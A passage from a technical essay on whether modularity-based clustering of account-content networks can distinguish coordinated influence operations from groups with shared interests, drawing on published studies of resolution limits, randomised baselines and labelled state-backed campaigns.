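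Evolutionary methods work on many partitions at once, which makes the search less likely to get stuck on one that small changes can't improve. *Evolutionary method for finding communities in bipartite networks* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2011) represents a partition by having every node point to one of its neighbours. Nodes connected by these pointers form a cluster. The method copies high-scoring partitions and discards low-scoring ones, then changes some of the pointers at random. It changes the lower-scoring of the remaining partitions more and never alters the best one.

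None of these methods shows how far its result is from the best possible score. A 2023 study of ordinary modularity gives its finding in its title, *Heuristic Modularity Maximization Algorithms for Community Detection Rarely Return an Optimal Partition or Anything Similar*.

### Small cells disappear in large datasets

The highest-scoring partition can be wrong even if the search finds it. Barber expected his score to have a resolution limit, meaning it would merge small clusters in large networks, and later researchers confirmed this.

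The limit follows from the formula. Take two clusters, *r* and *s*, and let *e_rs* be the number of edges between them. Merging them brings those edges inside a cluster. It also raises the number of edges expected by chance, from (*K_r D_r* + *K_s D_s*)/*m* to (*K_r* + *K_s*)(*D_r* + *D_s*)/*m*. The difference is (*K_r D_s* + *K_s D_r*)/*m*, so merging raises *Q* whenever

*e_rs* > (*K_r D_s* + *K_s D_r*)/*m*

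The right-hand side shrinks as *m* grows, even if the additional edges have nothing to do with either cluster.

Suppose two cells each have five accounts that all share the same five items, and one account in the first cell also shares one item from the second. The first cell's accounts have a total degree of 26 and its items 25. The second cell's accounts have 25 and its items 26. The threshold is (26 × 26 + 25 × 25)/*m*, or 1,301/*m*. Once the network has more than 1,301 edges, the threshold falls below 1, the number of edges between the cells, and the two cells score higher as one cluster.

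Larger groups stay separate in larger networks, but they can merge too. Suppose the fifty tax accounts and the fifty football supporters had all shared every one of their own group's ten articles. If one share connected the groups, they would merge in a network with more than 501,001 edges. If ten shares connected them, five in each direction, they would merge in a network with more than 51,005 edges. Datasets of this size are common in social media research, so a single cluster could easily contain both an operation and an unrelated group of fans.

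A cell may also disappear into a much larger community. If one account in a five-by-five cell shares an item from a community whose accounts and items each have a total degree of 1,000, that single link is enough to merge the two once the network has more than 51,000 edges. A completely isolated cell won't be merged this way, because merging clusters with no edges between them always lowers *Q*. But AI-run accounts that post about sport or celebrities to look normal will not be isolated.

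Li and colleagues illustrate the problem with a ring of identical groups, each connected to the next by one edge, and Ghosh and Bassler derive an equivalent condition. In a ring of four groups, each with two accounts and two items, keeping the groups separate gives a *Q* of 0.55 and merging them in pairs gives 0.40. In a ring of twelve such groups, keeping them separate gives 0.717 and merging them in pairs gives 0.733, so merging scores higher only because the network is larger.

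Widening a data collection may therefore hide a cell that a narrower collection would have shown. An investigator can limit the data to one topic or a few days, or search again within each large cluster, where *m* is smaller. But searching within a cluster will probably split it whether or not it has real subgroups, so the investigator needs further evidence before treating the pieces as separate operations.

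### What a resolution parameter costs

Investigators can also multiply the number of edges expected by chance by a resolution parameter, usually written γ. Setting γ above 1 reduces how much merging two groups adds to the modularity score. In a network with 100,000 edges, for example, the two five-by-five cells separate once γ is above about 77.

However, the same setting also breaks up large groups. Consider an isolated group with *E* edges spread evenly among its accounts and items. Splitting it in half puts half of its edges between clusters, and this raises the score whenever γ is greater than *m*/*E*. Such a group with 20,000 of the network's 100,000 edges would split once γ was above 5. Any γ high enough to separate the two cells would also split every evenly connected group with more than 1,301 edges, however large the network.

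Lancichinetti and Fortunato (2011), in *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection*, found that in ordinary modularity, low settings of the resolution parameter merge small groups and high settings split large ones. When a network's groups differ widely in size, tuning the parameter may therefore not recover them all. Social media data has such differences, since a cell of five accounts may appear alongside a fan community of thousands.

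Ghosh and Bassler's density adjustment avoids part of the problem. With their default setting, two complete five-by-five groups in a very large network stay separate until about 21 edges connect them, whereas under Barber's score one edge is enough to merge them. The investigator still has to choose a scale. In a test network with small groups nested inside larger ones, different settings produced 6, 36 or 216 clusters, and all three results were correct because the network had structure at each level.

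Li and colleagues replace modularity with a score based on the density of each cluster. Their method found 42 clusters among the Scottish directors, compared with 20 for Barber's modularity. They consider the 42 clusters better, mainly because those clusters score higher on density, but density is what their method maximises. Nobody has an independent record of how many groups the directors formed.

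### High scores in random networks

A high *Q* doesn't show that a network has real clusters. Peixoto (2021), in *Modularity maximization considered harmful*, generated random networks in which each of 1,000 nodes had five edges. A partition chosen at random had a modularity close to zero, as expected. The highest-scoring partition had a much higher modularity and appeared to show 15 clear communities, none of which was used to generate the network.

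The null model gives the expected number of edges inside a cluster that someone chose before looking at the data. An investigator who searches through millions of partitions chooses after looking, and will find some that score well by chance. Peixoto compares this to data dredging, in which a researcher tests many hypotheses and reports only the ones that worked.

He then examined 263 real networks from many fields and randomised each one while keeping every node's degree. The search found roughly as many communities in the randomised networks as in the originals, and the two numbers were strongly correlated. So the number of communities found is poor evidence of how many groups there are. He tested ordinary modularity, but Barber's score has the same weakness because it also compares a partition chosen by searching with the average for partitions chosen in advance.

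Sparse data makes this worse. If most accounts share only a few items, chance alone will leave some small sets of accounts and items unconnected to the rest. Each fragment becomes its own cluster, and many small, separate clusters give a high score. This is another reason to remove accounts with little activity before starting.

### Different partitions with almost the same score

In a 2009 blog post called *The trouble with community detection*, the network scientist Aaron Clauset announced that he and two colleagues had found "serious degeneracies" in modularity. They meant that a network can have a great many different partitions with almost the same score.

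Bongiorno, London and colleagues (2017), in *Core of communities in bipartite networks*, measured how much partitions with nearly equal modularity can differ. They took a network of 13,861 physicists and their papers, projected it onto the physicists, and ran Louvain 1,000 times. The ten best partitions had modularities between 0.8666 and 0.8670. The average adjusted Rand index between them was only 0.65, where 1 means identical partitions and about 0 means no more agreement than chance would predict. An investigator who picked the top result would be choosing between substantially different groupings based on a difference in the fourth decimal place of modularity.

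Some networks are more stable. When Bongiorno and colleagues repeated the exercise with films linked by shared actors, the average agreement was at least 0.94 in every period they examined. An investigator can't tell in advance how stable a network will be, so they need to run the search many times and measure how well the results agree.

Small choices in preparing the data can also determine which partition scores highest. Morea (2026), in *Constrained Enumeration Reveals Hidden Optima and Precision-Dependent Degeneracy in Modularity-Based Community Detection*, rounded the edge weights in a network of European research projects to two decimal places and then to three. Many partitions tied for the top score at two decimal places, but using three broke some of the ties and could make one partition look like the unique best answer. This matters for account-content networks in which investigators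 weight edges by an item's rarity, because nobody knows the right weights to three decimal places.

### Peixoto's alternative and the case for exploration

Peixoto thinks researchers should stop using modularity to infer how a network formed, and recommends fitting a stochastic block model instead. This is a model of how a network might have been generated, in which every node belongs to a group and the probability of an edge between two nodes depends on their groups. A degree-corrected version also allows for some nodes being more active or popular than others. Fitting the model means finding the groups that most plausibly produced the observed edges.

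As Fortunato and Hric explain in *Community detection in networks: A user guide* (2016), an unrestricted search for the groups that best fit the edges puts every node in its own group. One solution is to choose the model that gives the shortest complete description of the data. The description states the groups and the rates of connection between them, then lists the edges given that information. Adding a group lengthens the first part, so it is worthwhile only if it shortens the second part by more. In a random network no division should save enough, so the method should report a single group.

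Block models can also find smaller groups than modularity. In a connected network with *E* edges, ordinary modularity can find at most √(2*E*) clusters, or about 1,414 in a network with a million edges. With a nested version of the block model, the maximum number of groups grows almost in proportion to the number of nodes. Peixoto generated a network with 30 communities, of which modularity found 18 and a block model found all 30. When he added one large community, modularity merged the small communities and split the large one, while the block model again identified the communities correctly. He generated both networks from a block model, which favours his method, but his comparison of 263 real networks with their randomised versions doesn't have this bias.

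Modularity also makes assumptions. Newman (2016), in *Community detection in networks: Modularity optimization and maximum likelihood are equivalent*, showed that maximising ordinary modularity is a special case of fitting a simple block model, in which every group follows the same rule for connections inside and outside it. This equivalence doesn't by itself justify the resulting partition statistically, because the fit includes no penalty for complexity. Even a uniformly random network has a best fit, which *Counting the number of metastable states in the modularity landscape* (2018) describes as "nothing but an overfit".

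Replying in *Practices versus modeling*, Jacomy accepts that inference is better when the model suits the data and the aim is to explain it, but argues that it isn't better when nobody can justify the model or the result is no use for the task. Many social scientists use clusters to explore a large network, sorting it into a manageable number of parts that they then read and interpret. On Jacomy's example, modularity gave more homogeneous clusters than Peixoto's method, which is useful for getting an overview even though it counts as a bias when building an explanatory model.

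Jacomy concedes that users often don't understand the methods they borrow, and another paper on these practices is titled *Unexplained because it works* (2024). *Cluster Ambiguity in Networks as Substantive Knowledge* (Jacomy, Elli and colleagues, 2025) treats uncertainty about clusters as worth studying in its own right. An account that moves between clusters from run to run may really belong to several communities.

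Both sides are right about different stages of an investigation. An analyst deciding which of 100,000 accounts to read first can use modularity, since a bad cluster only wastes some time. But telling a platform or the public that forty named accounts form one operation is a claim about why those accounts share the same content, and Peixoto's criticisms apply fully to it. A block model, which has a version for two-sided networks, would be a better basis for that claim, but it can't identify an operator either.

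### Checking a partition

The simplest check is to run the search many times, and Morea offers a rule for when to stop. After each run, the investigator records whether the partition is new, then uses the totals to estimate the chance that another run will produce a new one. If 200 runs have produced nine different partitions, the estimate is (9 + 1)/(200 + 2), or about 5%. The investigator stops when the estimate is precise enough and the chance is very probably below a limit chosen in advance.

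When this rule stops the search, the runs have stopped producing new partitions, but they may not have found the best one. Morea therefore adds a second stage, in which the investigator calculates how often the runs put each pair of nodes in the same cluster. Nodes that consistently stay together form a stable core, and the rest are "fuzzy". The investigator then fixes the core and systematically tries the possible positions of the fuzzy nodes. On the network of European research projects, this found partitions with higher modularity than repeated Louvain runs had. The gains can be tiny, so the list of stable and fuzzy nodes is probably more useful to an investigator than the improved score.

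Bongiorno and colleagues find cores by removing links that chance could explain before they cluster the network. They test whether each pair of nodes in the projection has more items in common than chance would predict. If one account shared 20 of 1,000 items and another shared 30, they would have 0.6 items in common on average by chance. The link is kept only if the actual number is too high to be a plausible accident, after allowing for the number of pairs tested. In the physicist network, this reduced 44,619 links to 7,768. The ten best partitions of the reduced network were identical.

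The drawback is that many nodes lose all their links and drop out. Bongiorno and colleagues describe their cores as precise but sometimes incomplete, so two accounts in the same core very probably belong together, but a core may leave out accounts that belong in it. This trade-off makes sense for an investigator who wants to avoid accusing innocent people. One weakness for social media is that the formula treats every item as equally likely to be shared. Two accounts that both posted the week's ten most popular links could pass the test without having anything unusual in common.

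To test whether a score is higher than chance would produce, an investigator can compare it with scores from randomised networks. A common way to randomise a network is to pick two edges and swap their ends, which leaves every node's degree unchanged. If a2 shared x2 and b2 shared y2, the swap links a2 to y2 and b2 to x2. The investigator skips any swap that would duplicate an existing edge, and makes enough swaps to scramble the network thoroughly. The investigator then runs the full search on each randomised network, with the same settings and number of runs, because scoring only the original clusters would ignore the search's effect on the score. If the real network scores higher than all of 99 randomised ones, a score that high would occur by chance in at most about one case in a hundred.

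Peixoto discusses this test in *Significant community structure via statistical tests?* (2021) and doubts that it can turn modularity into a method of inference. The test applies to the score of the whole network, not to any one cluster, so a network can pass because of a single real group even when the search has divided everything else into meaningless pieces. An investigator interested in one cluster should therefore also check that it is stable across runs and that clusters of the same size in the randomised networks are less dense.

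Passing all of these checks is evidence only against a null model in which people choose what to share at random. A cluster of football supporters would also pass, because they don't choose at random.

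## Can shared interest produce the same clusters as coordination?

Shared interest can produce the same clusters as coordination. When it does, no method that uses only the account-content network can identify the cause. More often the two causes produce similar but not identical networks, and an investigator has to judge whether the difference is large enough to act on.

### One table, two causes

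Barber's score depends only on the table of shares and the partition. If an operator's accounts and a fan club produce the same table, every partition gets the same *Q* in both cases, so the best partition and its score relative to randomised networks are also the same. However many times an investigator runs the search, they can't tell from the results whether coordination or shared interest produced the clusters. *Community detection in graphs* (2009) notes that other null models are possible, but any alternative calculated from the same table would have the same limitation.

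Peel, Larremore and Clauset (2016) prove a general version of this in *The ground truth about metadata and community detection in networks*. They treat a network as the output of a process acting on a set of true groups, and show that different processes with different true groups can produce the same network. Links alone therefore can't show which process produced the network.

A karate club whose 34 members split into two factions after a dispute illustrates the problem. Fitting a stochastic block model to the members' social ties gives two good ways to divide the club into two groups. One matches the factions, and the other, which fits better, separates leaders from followers. Even the record of who joined which faction doesn't perfectly reflect people's loyalties. One member supported the club's president but joined the instructor's faction because he was two weeks from his black belt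 exam and would otherwise have had to retrain as a novice.

Real operators and real fans will rarely fill in identical tables, so the argument also needs a version for tables that are merely similar. Each cause produces some tables more often than others. Let *P*(*t*) be the probability that coordination produces table *t*, and *R*(*t*) the probability that shared interest does. The total variation distance between the two causes, or TV, is

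TV = ½ Σ |*P*(*t*) − *R*(*t*)|

where the sum covers every possible table. TV is 0 if the two causes produce every table equally often, and 1 if they never produce the same table. It also equals the largest gap between the probabilities that the two causes give to any set of tables.

This limits how well any detection rule can do. A rule flags some set of tables, *S*, as coordinated. It misses real coordination with probability 1 − *P*(*S*) and wrongly flags shared interest with probability *R*(*S*). If the two causes are equally likely, the rule's error rate is the average of these two probabilities, (1 − [*P*(*S*) − *R*(*S*)])/2. Since *P*(*S*) − *R*(*S*) can't exceed TV, every rule has an error rate of at least (1 − TV)/2.

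Suppose, for example, that we sort tables into three kinds, and that operators and fan clubs produce them at these invented rates:

| Pattern of sharing | Operators | Fan clubs |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly every account shares every item | 50% | 20% |
| Most accounts share most items | 40% | 40% |
| Accounts share a few items each | 10% | 40% |

The differences are 30, 0 and 30 percentage points, so TV is 0.3 and the lowest possible error rate is 0.35, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. A rule that flags only the first pattern achieves 0.35, the average of its two error rates, because it misses half of the operators and wrongly flags a fifth of the fan clubs. A rule based on *Q* alone can't do better, since *Q* is computed only from the table and its partition.

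In practice the two causes aren't equally likely. If 100 of 10,000 groups are operations, the same rule flags 50 operations and 1,980 fan clubs, so only about 2.5% of the groups it flags are operations. A rule that never flagged anything would have an error rate of 1%, so when operations are rare, a low error rate is little evidence that a rule can detect them.

### A topic with only 25 items

Shared interest alone can make two accounts look coordinated. Suppose a dataset has 2,000 equally popular items and two accounts each share 20 of them. If each account picks its items independently and at random from all 2,000, they will have 20 × 20/2,000 = 0.2 items in common on average. If both accounts instead follow a topic with only 25 items and pick their 20 from those in the same way, they will have 20 × 20/25 = 16 items in common on average, without any coordination. They must have at least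 15 in common, because each account skips only five of the 25 items.

If the two accounts had chosen at random from all 2,000 items, the chance of 16 or more in common would be less than one in 10³¹. A statistical test would therefore reject the assumption that both accounts choose at random from the whole dataset. It would rule out nothing else, and nobody would expect football supporters to choose that way.

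The same thing can happen across an entire network. Suppose there are 80 topics, each with 25 items and 25 followers, and every follower shares 20 of the topic's items and nothing else, without coordinating with anyone. All 2,000 accounts are equally active, and if the choices within each topic are evenly spread, all 2,000 items have 20 sharers each. The network has 40,000 edges. Each topic contains 500 of them, compared with the 500 × 500/40,000 = 6.25 expected under Barber's null model. Grouping accounts and items by topic gives a *Q* of 0.9875.

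Real supporters of a football club also share content about work, politics and their families. This lowers their modularity score, but they can still look like a coordinated cluster because Barber's null model contains no topics. It predicts how often two people would overlap if they shared no interests, but an investigator needs to know how much overlap a shared interest produces without coordination.

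### When the table does carry information

The table's usefulness depends on how the operator's accounts choose articles. Two supporters who each choose 20 of 25 articles at random have only a 1 in 53,130 chance of choosing the same 20, so independent choice is a very poor explanation if all fifty tax accounts share the same 20. Supporters might still produce identical lists if they all use a tool that automatically posts every article from one website, but the investigator can check for that. An operator can also instruct each account to choose its own 20 articles at random. The operator's accounts and the supporters would then produce the same tables equally often, so TV would be 0 and no rule could distinguish them better than chance.

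An investigator can also work backwards from the overlap to the size of the pool the accounts chose from. If two accounts each share 20 items and 16 of them are the same, independent choice would require a pool of about 20 × 20/16 = 25 items. The investigator can then look for a pool of that size, such as the sports page of a local newspaper, a newsletter or a list of trending posts. If the 16 items are all recent articles about one club, shared interest in the club is the obvious explanation.

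Shared interest is a much weaker explanation when accounts repeatedly share the same obscure items and those items have no common source. Suppose ten accounts all share the same 12 pages, which come from unrelated websites and cover different subjects, and hardly anyone else shares any of them. An ordinary reader would have no obvious place to find all 12. The investigator can tell from the table that the pages are obscure and that the same accounts shared all of them, but has to check for a common source by reading the pages and finding out where people might have seen them.

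Peel and colleagues also prove that all community detection methods are equally accurate when averaged over every possible problem. A method can do better on a particular kind of problem only if its assumptions suit how those networks form. An investigator who knows how a given operator works and how fans of a given subject behave can therefore learn more from the same table than one who applies a general-purpose score.

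### Science and conspiracy pages on Facebook

Ordinary users form clusters that follow their interests. *Science vs Conspiracy* (Bessi, Coletto and colleagues, 2014) studied 73 public Italian Facebook pages, of which 34 published science news and 39 published conspiracy theories and other alternative news. The pages produced 271,296 posts between 2010 and 2014, and about 280,000 people commented on them.

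Bessi and colleagues built a two-sided network linking people to the pages whose posts they had commented on. They projected it onto the pages, weighting each link by the number of commenters the two pages shared, and then ran two algorithms that maximise ordinary modularity. Both sorted the pages into science and conspiracy "with a good approximation", although neither used any information about what the pages published. The 2015 version of *Science vs Conspiracy* linked pages through people who had liked posts on both, and compared the results of the same kinds of algorithm with the researchers' own labels.

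People's activity helps explain why this worked. Bessi and colleagues called someone polarised if at least 95% of their likes went to one kind of page. By that measure, 77% of the people who liked science posts were polarised, as were 92% of those who liked conspiracy posts. Polarised conspiracy followers made 0.9% of their comments on science pages, while polarised science followers made 9.7% of theirs on conspiracy pages. Bessi and colleagues suggest that many of these science followers were trying to stop unsupported claims from spreading. Some of the links between pages therefore came from arguments, but the clusters still followed the two subjects.

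This is good evidence that shared interest can produce clusters on a large scale, because a common plan is very unlikely to explain the habits of hundreds of thousands of people. It is weaker evidence about Barber's score, since the study used a projection and clustered pages instead of accounts. Bessi and colleagues had chosen pages from two opposed camps, so the network was likely to divide in two. They also didn't check for fake accounts, so the data may have included some.

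### Campaigners in the 2019 UK election

Political campaigns are a harder test, because their supporters share interests and some of them also work together. *Coordinated Behavior on Social Media in 2019 UK General Election* examined 11.3 million tweets from the month before the vote. It focused on the 10,782 accounts that retweeted most, which made up 1% of users but produced 39% of the tweets. The researchers compared accounts by the messages they retweeted, giving more weight to unpopular messages. They then removed links that carried little statistical information and used the Louvain method to search for clusters.

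They found seven communities. The four largest were Conservatives, Labour supporters, people promoting tactical voting against the Conservatives, and Scottish National Party supporters. Of the three smaller ones, one campaigned for women born in the 1950s who had lost out when the state pension age rose, another opposed a tax measure called the loan charge, and the third attacked Labour, mainly over antisemitism.

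To measure coordination, the researchers removed the weakest links step by step and recorded which accounts remained. Most of the loan charge campaigners were still connected when only the strongest 10% of the network's links were left. The most coordinated communities were the small groups of activists and political opponents, not the supporters of the main parties.

As the 25-item example suggests, the retweets of people campaigning about a single tax, such as the loan charge, will overlap more than those of a national party's supporters, even if the campaigners never speak to each other, because they have far fewer messages to retweet. Weighting unpopular messages more heavily makes the campaigners look even more alike, because messages about the loan charge are obscure to most people but familiar to everyone in the campaign. So obscurity by itself is weak evidence of coordination when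 the messages have an obvious common source.

The campaigners may well have had a plan too, as honest activists often do, so the ranking could be right about coordination and still be a poor guide to deception. Twitter's suspensions also suggest this for the pension campaign, where the share of suspended accounts fell as measured coordination rose. The researchers thought this might indicate an authentic grassroots movement. Bot-detection scores had almost no relationship with coordination, although they were higher overall for the loan charge group.

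Later researchers could not settle the question with the same data. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues, 2026) used it to study how far coordinated accounts spread messages. They state that their labels for the UK accounts indicate coordination but not inauthenticity, because the available data cannot show whether the accounts were authentic. For a second set of accounts, from state-backed operations, they could use labels for inauthentic behaviour because the platform had identified those accounts itself.

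### State campaigns compared with politicians and academics

A detector can look very accurate if researchers test it only against random users, who have little in common. In *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020) used a harder test, comparing ten campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states with accounts from the US Congress (527), the UK Parliament (568), academic and professional security researchers (818), and randomly chosen users (543). They included the politicians because legislators discuss divisive subjects and coordinate to pass laws. The security researchers were meant to represent people with a common interest, such as fans of the same sports team.

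For each day in 2018 and 2019, Vargas and colleagues built six networks for every campaign and community. One linked accounts that retweeted each other. The other five linked accounts that, within one minute of each other, posted the same text, hashtag or link, mentioned the same user, or retweeted the same accounts. They summarised each network with seven numbers, such as the average number of links per account, and trained a standard classifier on the resulting 42 numbers. The classifier therefore used timing information that a table of zeros and ones lacks.

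They measured precision, the share of flagged activity that really came from a campaign, and recall, the share of campaign activity that the classifier flagged. F1 combines the two into one score, with a maximum of 1. These were the results when they pooled activity by week:

| Campaigns in the test | Campaigns among 20 training groups | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Already known | 5 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
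| Already known | 2 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| New | 5 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| New | 2 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

The classifier was excellent at recognising new activity from campaigns and communities it had trained on. So these campaigns left traces that differed from those of politicians and academics, and the total variation distance between the two must have been large. But each campaign differed from ordinary activity in its own way, so what the classifier learned from some campaigns applied poorly to others. On new campaigns and communities, even in the better case, about 40% of what it flagged was legitimate.

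Precision was much lower when campaigns were rarer. Part of that drop may have come from training on two campaigns instead of five, but rarity alone would also reduce precision. Campaigns are presumably much rarer on a real platform than in either version of the test.

Vargas and colleagues looked at the ten days on which the classifier most often mistook a legitimate community for a campaign. Three coincided with public events: the 2019 State of the Union address, the US president's declaration of a national emergency that February, and Remembrance Sunday in the UK. On those days, politicians reacted to the same event with similar retweets and hashtags. The other seven days had no clear trigger and relatively little coordinated activity.

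Vargas and colleagues describe a similar trade-off in the abstract of what appears to be an earlier version of the paper. They report that during the COVID-19 pandemic, when political bodies increased their coordinated activity, a classifier set to recognise most harmless activity missed nearly 25% of campaign activity. When the classifier was set to catch most campaign activity, it misclassified 46% of legitimate coordination.

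Politicians are an imperfect stand-in for football supporters because they have party whips, press officers and agreed messages. Some of the false alarms therefore involved real but honest coordination. This makes the study better evidence that detectors misclassify honest coordination as deceptive than that they misclassify shared interest as coordination.

### Control accounts and the case of cooperating states

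A dispute about cooperation between states shows how much the comparison group matters. *Evidence of Inter-state Coordination amongst State-backed Information Operations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) examined 84,262 accounts that Twitter had linked to state-backed operations. It counted retweets, replies, mentions and quotes between accounts belonging to different states, and reported intentional, strategic cooperation among thirteen states.

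The operations did interact with each other, but this was a small part of their activity. Cuba's accounts, for example, interacted 6,649 times with those of other states, out of about 4.8 million tweets. Wang and colleagues had other evidence, such as contact between states often peaking at different times from contact within them. However, they assumed from the start that every interaction between two states' accounts was coordinated, and didn't compare the amount of contact with what ordinary users interested in the same subjects would produce.

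*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) added that comparison. It covered 26 campaigns from 16 countries, along with control accounts that had discussed the same topics over the same period. The combined dataset for operations from Egypt and the United Arab Emirates had 3,898 campaign accounts and 10,876 control accounts.

They looked for two kinds of coordination. One was direct contact through retweets and replies, which they measured by giving each account a suspiciousness score. The score multiplies the share of the account's retweets or replies that went to the other state's campaign by the number of those retweets or replies per original post from that campaign. If an account makes 100 retweets, and ten are of a campaign that wrote 50 posts, its score is 10/100 × 10/50 = 0.02. If an account makes 1,000 retweets, and ten are of a campaign that wrote 5,000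 posts, its score is only 0.00002. The second score is lower because a busy account is much more likely to come across a large campaign by accident.

Pantè and colleagues also measured similarity between accounts from different states, based on how much they retweeted the same posts, shared links to the same websites, used the same hashtags, wrote similar text, or retweeted the same sources within ten seconds of a post. For each pair of states and each kind of behaviour, they used the Mann–Whitney U test to check whether the campaign accounts had higher values than the control accounts. This test ranks all the values together and checks whether one group tends to rank higher.

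None of the 197 tests found a significant difference. When Pantè and colleagues added up the contact between states, Qatar's operation seemed connected to that of Egypt and the Emirates. Comparison with the control accounts gave *p*-values of 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies, so a gap at least as large would occur nearly half the time even with no real difference. Russia, China and Iran also seemed to coordinate in the combined similarity data, but that pattern disappeared in comparison with the controls. People who follow the same conflicts, including state operatives who post about them, tend to retweet the same posts.

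These results remove the evidence for cooperation between the states tested, but they don't prove that none took place. Pantè and colleagues had control accounts for only seven of the thirteen states Wang and colleagues studied, and none for the others, including Saudi Arabia, Serbia and Turkey. Some groups were also tiny, such as the 29 accounts in Qatar's operation. Pantè and colleagues chose control accounts by hashtag, which they acknowledge could make the comparison group too broad or too narrow. If the group is too broad, it includes people who care less about the subject, which makes ordinary enthusiasts look suspicious by comparison.

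An investigator studying the fifty tax accounts would therefore want to compare them with other people who oppose the tax. If those people share the same ten articles just as often, the cluster isn't evidence of a plan. If they typically share only two or three of the ten, the cluster needs an explanation beyond opposition to the tax, and a common plan becomes more plausible.

### Operators inside real communities

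A cluster can contain coordinated accounts even if most of its members are real people with a common interest. Operators often join existing communities, and a clustering method will then group their accounts with the people they imitate.

In *Examining Trolls and Polarization with a Retweet Network*, Stewart, Arif and Starbird (2018) studied tweets from 2016 about shootings and the Black Lives Matter movement. They linked 22,020 accounts by who retweeted whom, then clustered them with Infomap, which looks for groups where information tends to circulate. Two clusters contained 92% of the accounts. One was left-leaning and mostly supported Black Lives Matter, and the other was right-leaning and mostly supported Donald Trump.

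Stewart and colleagues then checked the accounts against a list of those Twitter had linked to the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake social media accounts. They found 22 of the agency's accounts among the 10,681 in the left-leaning cluster and seven among the 9,509 in the right-leaning one. The clustering had split one operation between two large communities without separating its accounts from the others in either. Two of the fake accounts were among the ten most retweeted in the left-leaning cluster.

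In *Acting the Part*, the same researchers (Arif, Stewart and Starbird, 2018) studied how the accounts fitted in so well by reading their tweets, archived profiles and linked websites. Accounts on the left presented themselves as proud African Americans or as local Black news outlets. Those on the right posed as white conservatives who supported gun rights, or as political groups, such as an unofficial account for Tennessee Republicans. Each set tailored its posts to its own audience, and the posts rarely spread from one cluster to the other.

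Arif and colleagues started with 96 of the agency's accounts and kept the 29 best integrated into the network, so the sample favours accounts that blended in. Twitter's list contained at least one account that didn't belong to the agency, and probably left out others that did. The researchers therefore warn against comparing the 22 accounts on the left with the seven on the right. These limits don't change the main finding that accounts run by one organisation can end up in two opposed clusters.

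This study used retweets between accounts, but Barber's score would have the same problem. Suppose an account in a large network shares 18 items that are popular in a community and two articles that its operator wants to promote. Maximising the score would group the account with the community. Removing the whole cluster would then take down the accounts of thousands of real people, while clearing it would leave the operator's account running.

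### Using a cluster as a lead

A cluster can still be a useful lead when its cause is unknown, as long as the investigator treats the cause as an open question. Peel and colleagues say their theorems don't make community detection pointless, and Vargas and colleagues intend their classifier to give human analysts evidence, not to suspend accounts automatically.

In the invented example with three patterns of sharing, operators produced the tightest pattern 50% of the time and fan clubs 20% of the time, so finding that pattern multiplies the odds of an operation by 2.5. If only 1% of groups are operations, about 39 in 40 groups with the tightest pattern will still be innocent. But an analyst who uses the pattern as a lead will find operations about two and a half times as fast as one who picks groups at random.

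Most of the coordinated groups that *Israel-Hamas War on X* identified were engaged in advocacy, solidarity or humanitarian work, so treating coordination as a sign of harm would have misclassified them. Four groups looked more like inauthentic operations. They concentrated their retweets on a few targets, posted almost nothing original and copied text from templates. The clusters brought these groups to the researchers' attention, but the researchers needed other evidence to distinguish them from the rest. The study recommends reserving suspensions for coordinated groups with evidence of harm, and treating the others as potentially legitimate unless further evidence emerges.

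Treating clusters as leads also has drawbacks. An analyst who worked through the UK election data from the most coordinated accounts down would have started with tax and pension campaigners, and scrutinized them mainly because they cared about a narrow subject. Accounts like the Internet Research Agency's would have attracted little attention, because the clusters around them were large, political and made up mostly of real people. An investigator who follows only the tightest clusters will therefore tend to find small groups of committed people and miss operators who have worked to blend in.

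## How well do co-sharing clusters recover known influence operations?

Platforms have attributed some accounts to known influence operations, and researchers can use these labels to measure how often a cluster of accounts matches a real operation. Three recent studies tested detection methods on the same 26 labelled operations. None of them tested Barber's score, so the evidence comes from closely related methods, most of which project an account-content network onto accounts and then look for groups.

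Researchers have used other forms of modularity on this kind of data. *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations* (Seckin, Pote and colleagues, 2024) lists a 2022 method called multi-view modularity clustering among the earlier detectors. The benchmarks below didn't include that method either.

### The usual procedure

Pacheco and colleagues describe a general procedure that covers many of these detectors. An investigator conjectures that independent people would rarely produce a certain behaviour, builds an account-content network from that behaviour, then projects and clusters the network.

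Pacheco and colleagues suggest modularity maximisation as one of several clustering methods for the last step of their approach. In their own case studies, they mostly removed weak links or chose behaviour that was suspicious in itself, then treated any accounts still joined by a chain of links as a group. They used modularity only to divide a group of 722 accounts that had passed 181 handles around, which the Louvain method split into 13 subgroups. They suspected that these were different campaigns by the same people, but left the question for later work.

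The procedure can find very different kinds of groups at once. Matching hashtag sequences from one day in October 2018 produced 32 groups. The 404 accounts in the largest group had all posted calls for gun control through the same app. One pair of accounts promoted an online casino, and another promoted election candidates endorsed by an animal welfare fund. The matching posts in each case probably have a common source, but only some of these groups would interest someone looking for an influence operation.

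Pacheco and colleagues checked their results by reading accounts by hand and calculating precision. They couldn't calculate recall this way, because nobody knew how many coordinated accounts the method had missed. Precision depended on what they counted as a success. It was low in the cryptocurrency study because many flagged accounts were coordinating about something else.

### Twenty-six operations and their control accounts

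Labelled data addresses the recall problem. Seckin and colleagues started with 26 campaigns that Twitter had attributed to 16 state actors and added about 303,000 control accounts with more than 13 million posts.

To choose the controls, they collected every hashtag that an operation's accounts had used, along with the dates of use. They then looked for other accounts that had used the same hashtag on the same date, and downloaded up to 100 of each account's posts from that date. If an operation's account used #election on 10 September 2019, for example, the controls would include other people who used #election that day. The downloaded posts could be about anything, so the data also covers some of the controls' other interests.

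This is a much better comparison than random users, but the operation accounts come with their full histories, which can cover years, while a control account may appear for only a day. The table shows five of the datasets, with averages calculated from their published totals.

| Dataset | Operation accounts | Control accounts | Posts per operation account | Posts per control account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
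| Russia, third dataset | 5 | 780 | 274 | 41 |
| Qatar | 29 | 19,481 | 7,595 | 41 |
| Egypt and the Emirates | 240 | 370 | 895 | 40 |
| Cuba | 503 | 30,099 | 9,547 | 45 |
| Emirates | 3,658 | 10,545 | 362 | 36 |

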